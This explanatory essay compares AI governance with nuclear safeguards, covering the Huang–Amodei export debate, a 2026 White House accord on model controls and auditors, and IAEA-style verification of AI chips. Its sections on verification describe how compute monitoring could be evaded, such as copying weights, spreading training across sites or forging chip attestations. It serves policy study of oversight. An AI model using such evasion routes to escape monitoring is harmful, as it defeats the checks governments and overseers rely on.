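Huang called the analogy "lunacy" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. Patel had asked what would happen if China used Nvidia's chips to train a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of computing power, and that China already had plenty of it. He thought talking to Chinese researchers would be safer than turning China into an enemy.

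He later told students at Stanford that the analogy was "stupid". He said that a billion people have Nvidia's processors and that he recommends them to his own family, but he doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* also reports his strategic argument that America gains if the whole world builds its AI on American hardware, and that the Chinese military would avoid such hardware anyway.

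Both men have money at stake. Nvidia earns more if it can sell chips to China. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would have a harder time without those chips. But Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic, so Amodei was criticising one of his own backers. These interests are a reason to check both men's arguments, but they do not show who is right.

Huang's remark about his family shows that a chip is not a weapon. Amodei can accept that, because the worry is what a rival state could do with very large numbers of chips. As a reader commented beneath the Tom's Hardware article, a single processor is more like 0.001% of a bomb factory. Huang's point about supply is better, because withholding something China already has would achieve little. But if Chinese developers had all the computing power they wanted, it is hard to see why selling to them was worth so much lobbying. His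 assurance about the Chinese military is also doubtful, since public documents show that universities with deep ties to China's military industry acquired servers containing Nvidia chips.

Amodei claims more with his analogy than his case requires. A bomb is a finished weapon, while a chip is a component with mainly civilian uses, and China has had its own nuclear weapons since 1964. He needs to show only that the chips would help a rival catch up in a technology with military uses. Another reader suggested a closer precedent, the Cray supercomputer, a general-purpose machine whose export the United States once controlled because it could help to design nuclear weapons. Officials could restrict it without claiming that it was itself a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn would add that such controls only delay competitors, so a government needs a plan for using the time.

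### The choice of 1946

State ownership of the bomb was a political choice, not a requirement of physics. Private companies did much of the Manhattan Project's work. The chemical firm DuPont, for example, built and ran the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. Congress made the US government the sole owner of the country's fissile material in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and allowed private ownership in 1964.

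The Baruch Plan of June 1946 would have taken the most dangerous nuclear work away from national governments, starting with the uranium mines. No country could have used a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto, and the plan failed. National ownership of nuclear weapons is partly the result of that failure, though critics of the comparison treat it as a fixed feature of the weapons.

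The choice was easier in 1946 than it would be now, because one government held all the bombs and had paid for the factories, whereas private investors have put enormous sums into AI. Some American officials want the state to take a larger part. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. But the program's purpose would be to win a race, and a government that owned the leading models for that reason might be no more cautious with them than a company.

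Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons rather than to the Industrial Revolution or electrification, for reasons that have little to do with ownership. He argues that AI and nuclear weapons both pose systemic risks and require coordination, and that both had early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. Speculation is a weak reason to choose nuclear weapons over electrification as the comparison, since investors speculated in electricity companies too. Inadequate institutions are a better reason, and the main American agreement of 2026 supports that point.

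### What the White House Accord binds companies to do

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should establish:

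- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

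The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies had to police themselves (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, and the text leaves open turning them into law "over time". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

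The companies agreed on dates in December. By the end of the month each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

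Unlike sector rules, the accord covers models still in training, before anyone has found a use for them. But a company that missed every deadline would not be fined, and each company chooses its own auditor. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

The accord is voluntary because its signatories wanted it that way, not because a government can't regulate private companies. Nvidia, one of the six, needed the same administration's permission to sell its H200 chips to China.

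## Could inspectors verify AI as the IAEA verifies nuclear material?

The companies that signed the White House Accord can choose their own auditors. Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must admit inspectors from the IAEA, who check that none of their nuclear material has gone missing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested the agency as a guide for AI, according to AI Frontiers. In response to earlier proposals of this kind, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that the nuclear model "would not work at all well" for such a different technology.

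### How the IAEA keeps its accounts

A state first declares what nuclear material it has, where the material is, and how each facility is designed. Inspectors then visit to count and weigh the items, and check their contents with radiation detectors and laboratory samples.

Inspectors compare the amount of material they measure with the amount that should be there. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If the inspectors find 104 kg, the missing kilogram is "material unaccounted for". It may be stuck in the pipes, the measurements may be wrong, or somebody may have taken it.

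At a large plant, measurement alone can't show whether an apparent shortage is theft or measurement error. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1% could be out by 80 kg even if none was stolen. So inspectors also seal containers and install cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits. To look for undeclared work, they wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can identify particles too small to see. If a particle is more highly enriched than anything the state has reported, the state has to explain it.

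Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA's glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the common understanding of the term as roughly enough material for one Nagasaki-type bomb. A skilled designer could use less, so the figure is partly a convention, but the physics behind it does not change.

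### North Korea and Iran

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single batch. The IAEA's samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more than once, and North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites where they expected to find the waste. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a month later, and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

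Watson, of the Hudson Institute, responded to OpenAI's 2023 proposal by arguing that the IAEA model had already failed. The case of North Korea supports that argument if the model is meant to stop a determined government. But the inspectors detected its false declaration, and everyone knew when they had to leave, so the failure was in how other governments responded.

In Iran, the inspectors have lost track of the material. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but that day Israel began a bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

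Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told its board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites in Iran. Another war broke out on 28 February 2026 and again damaged nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Grossi said in September that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors and had verified nothing on the ground for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power station in June (Anadolu's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*). In November, Bushehr was still the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter, and Iran's highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

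Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The bombing wrecked the plants, but afterwards nobody outside Iran could say where the uranium was. Bombing a data centre could have a similar result, because the developer might have copies of the model elsewhere.

An AI inspectorate would also give less warning. North Korea tested a bomb almost four years after expelling inspectors. A government that expelled inspectors from a data centre already full of chips might need only months to train a dangerous model.

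### What there is to count

Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. Nvidia's H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites or from the company that supplies the power. Inspectors could therefore treat chips somewhat as they treat uranium, but each step of safeguards would miss something.

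| IAEA step | Counterpart for AI | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A state declares its nuclear material | Chip makers and data-centre owners declare their chips | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before the rules began |
| Inspectors measure the material | Inspectors count chips and compare power use with the declared work | The purpose of a computation |
| Seals and cameras track it | Seals and monitoring devices protect the servers | Model weights copied over a network |
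| Samples reveal undeclared work | Satellite images, chip records and informants reveal hidden projects | Training on a small scale, or spread over many sites |

Chips are easier to police than plutonium in one respect. A stolen chip is out of date within a few years, while stolen plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years, stays dangerous for thousands of years.

Weights are much harder to control. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Someone could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. One server with eight H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the model and run it. Inspectors could watch every large data centre in the world and still miss that server. Copying also leaves the original in place, so inspectors checking an inventory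 would find nothing missing.

Better algorithms cause a different problem by lowering the amount of compute that is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 27,000 chips running for three months, and a treaty sets its threshold there. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, after three years 1,000 of the same chips would be enough, and the threshold would be 27 times too high. Those chips would draw 0.7 megawatts instead of 19 and could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

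Threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, a fixed compute threshold would be about 23 times too high after three years, with a range of 6 to 147 times. The estimate predates the recent use of AI in AI research, so the current rate may be faster.

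*The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) says that a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target". Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but each cut would bring more harmless projects under inspection. A compute threshold is better at catching the first developer to reach a new capability, who usually needs far more compute than those who follow. It could give governments a year or two to prepare for the later developers, but it couldn't keep those developers from gaining the capability indefinitely.

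Kamel also points out that the nuclear treaty paired inspection with a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to share the peaceful benefits of the technology. He thinks limits on compute would need a similar bargain, and the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan suggests he is right.

### Inspecting for what?

Physicists know how plutonium becomes a bomb, so the IAEA knows what to look for. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Stewart also argued from nuclear history that states act together only after they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises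 a similar argument, which concludes that researchers should identify specific pathways to catastrophe before anyone designs controls.

The demand for a specific pathway is excessive, because inspectors could check that nobody was training a model above an agreed size without knowing exactly how such a model might cause a disaster. Police likewise enforce speed limits without predicting each crash. Inspection methods also take time to develop. The IAEA began taking environmental samples routinely only in the 1990s, after the discovery that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from its inspectors.

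Stewart's point about politics is stronger, and three years later his condition is still not met. The United States and China would have to agree on the danger, but both are trying to get ahead. The IAEA is also a poor precedent for inspecting those two countries, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear powers and the agency does not check their weapons. A closer precedent is the 1987 INF Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors each watched the other side destroy missiles.

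### Checking what the chips are doing

Two technical reports from 2025 start from compute because it is the part of AI that inspectors can find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers how to locate AI chips, how to check that known chips are not doing a large training run, and how to confirm that safety test results are authentic. It recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. This makes sense because an owner can move chips to another building.

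*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale development and use. One relies on security features inside the chip, some on equipment outside it, and some on people. If a cheat defeats one layer, another might still expose the cheating. The main methods work roughly as follows:

- A chip can sign a certificate recording what software it ran. Some AI chips on sale already do a version of this to reassure customers who rent them, but a government that owns the chip can take it apart and try to forge the signature.
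- A device on the network cables can measure the traffic between chips. Chips that are training one large model together exchange far more data than chips that are each answering customers' questions.
- Sensors can measure power use, to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.
- Inspectors can rerun part of a declared computation on hardware they trust and see whether they get the same result.
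- Staff can report violations, if the agreement protects and rewards them.

Inspectors can catch a developer lying about its computing by rerunning a small sample of it. Suppose 5% of the segments a developer reports are false, and inspectors pick *n* segments at random. The chance that they catch at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 95% for 60 segments, however many there are in total. If only 1% are false, they need about 300 for the same chance. But this works only for chips the inspectors know about, and only if the developer cannot guess which segments they will choose.

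Some parts of such a system already exist, including power meters, network monitors, satellite images, whistleblower programmes and chips that can certify their software. No country has yet used them together to verify a treaty on AI. Engineers still have to build some of the equipment and show that the rest would withstand a government with years to attack it. Inspectors would also have to verify compliance without learning a company's trade secrets or a state's military secrets.

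Even a complete verification system would apply mainly to large projects. It could support a rule such as "nobody trains a model above this size without testing it first", but it could not enforce a ban on possessing a certain model, because a single copy on one server would violate the ban. The IAEA can therefore serve as a template for an agency that monitors large-scale compute, but not for one that would account for AI models as the IAEA accounts for plutonium.

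### Pathogens have no inspectorate

The CAIS statement listed AI alongside pandemics as well as nuclear war, but biology has no equivalent of the IAEA. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A pathogen is more like a file of model weights than like uranium in two respects: a laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial, and much of the equipment is also used to make vaccines.

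Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and of its own defensive research. AI companies could raise both objections to inspections of their data centres.

Engineered diseases are hard for inspectors to track, but nobody concludes that they deserve less attention than nuclear weapons. If anything, they need more attention of other kinds, such as vaccines and early detection. Poor verifiability is therefore a reason not to copy the IAEA for AI, but it doesn't weaken the claim that AI risk deserves similar priority. A promise without inspections may not be enough for AI either. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons.

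### The proposals of 2026

Grossi, who runs the agency that others want to copy, is sceptical. In an interview published by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti in July 2026, he said he was "not a big supporter" of what some call AI governance, because algorithms are so complex that it is almost impossible to take in what is happening in Russia, China and the United States. He asked how anyone could put all that together and pretend to be governing it. But he also wanted some common criteria, and thought governments should work with the leading companies to get minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. The interview's headline, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* ("Grossi opposes global control over artificial intelligence"), overstated his position.

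His doubts deserve some weight because he knows better than most how hard inspections are to enforce. They apply best to governing AI as a whole. An agency that watched only the largest training runs would have far less to monitor, and its work would include minimum guarantees from the leading companies.

One of his rivals to become the next UN Secretary-General took the opposite view. In an interview on 16 September, Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, called for the world to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. In the fullest account of the interview, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she argues that the United States and China must reach an agreement and that the work should start now. She does not explain what inspectors would check. Regulating AI "like nuclear weapons" could also mean very different things, since the existing rules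 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

António Guterres, the outgoing UN Secretary-General, made a more specific proposal on 23 November, when he asked governments at a summit in Barbados to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight". He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (AFP, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that AI companies must be accountable too, as makers are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

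Guterres's proposal borrows from several industries, so it does not depend on AI resembling uranium. But it needs the two leading countries to cooperate, and AFP called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while they compete. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) also warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI companies can alter global security faster than governments and international organisations can design rules.

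Some companies have meanwhile voluntarily given outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

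People inside a company can learn things that counting chips would not reveal, such as what a training run is for and how the resulting model behaves. But they work within limits the company has agreed to, and they have no right to search for undeclared projects at rival companies or in other countries that have not invited them.
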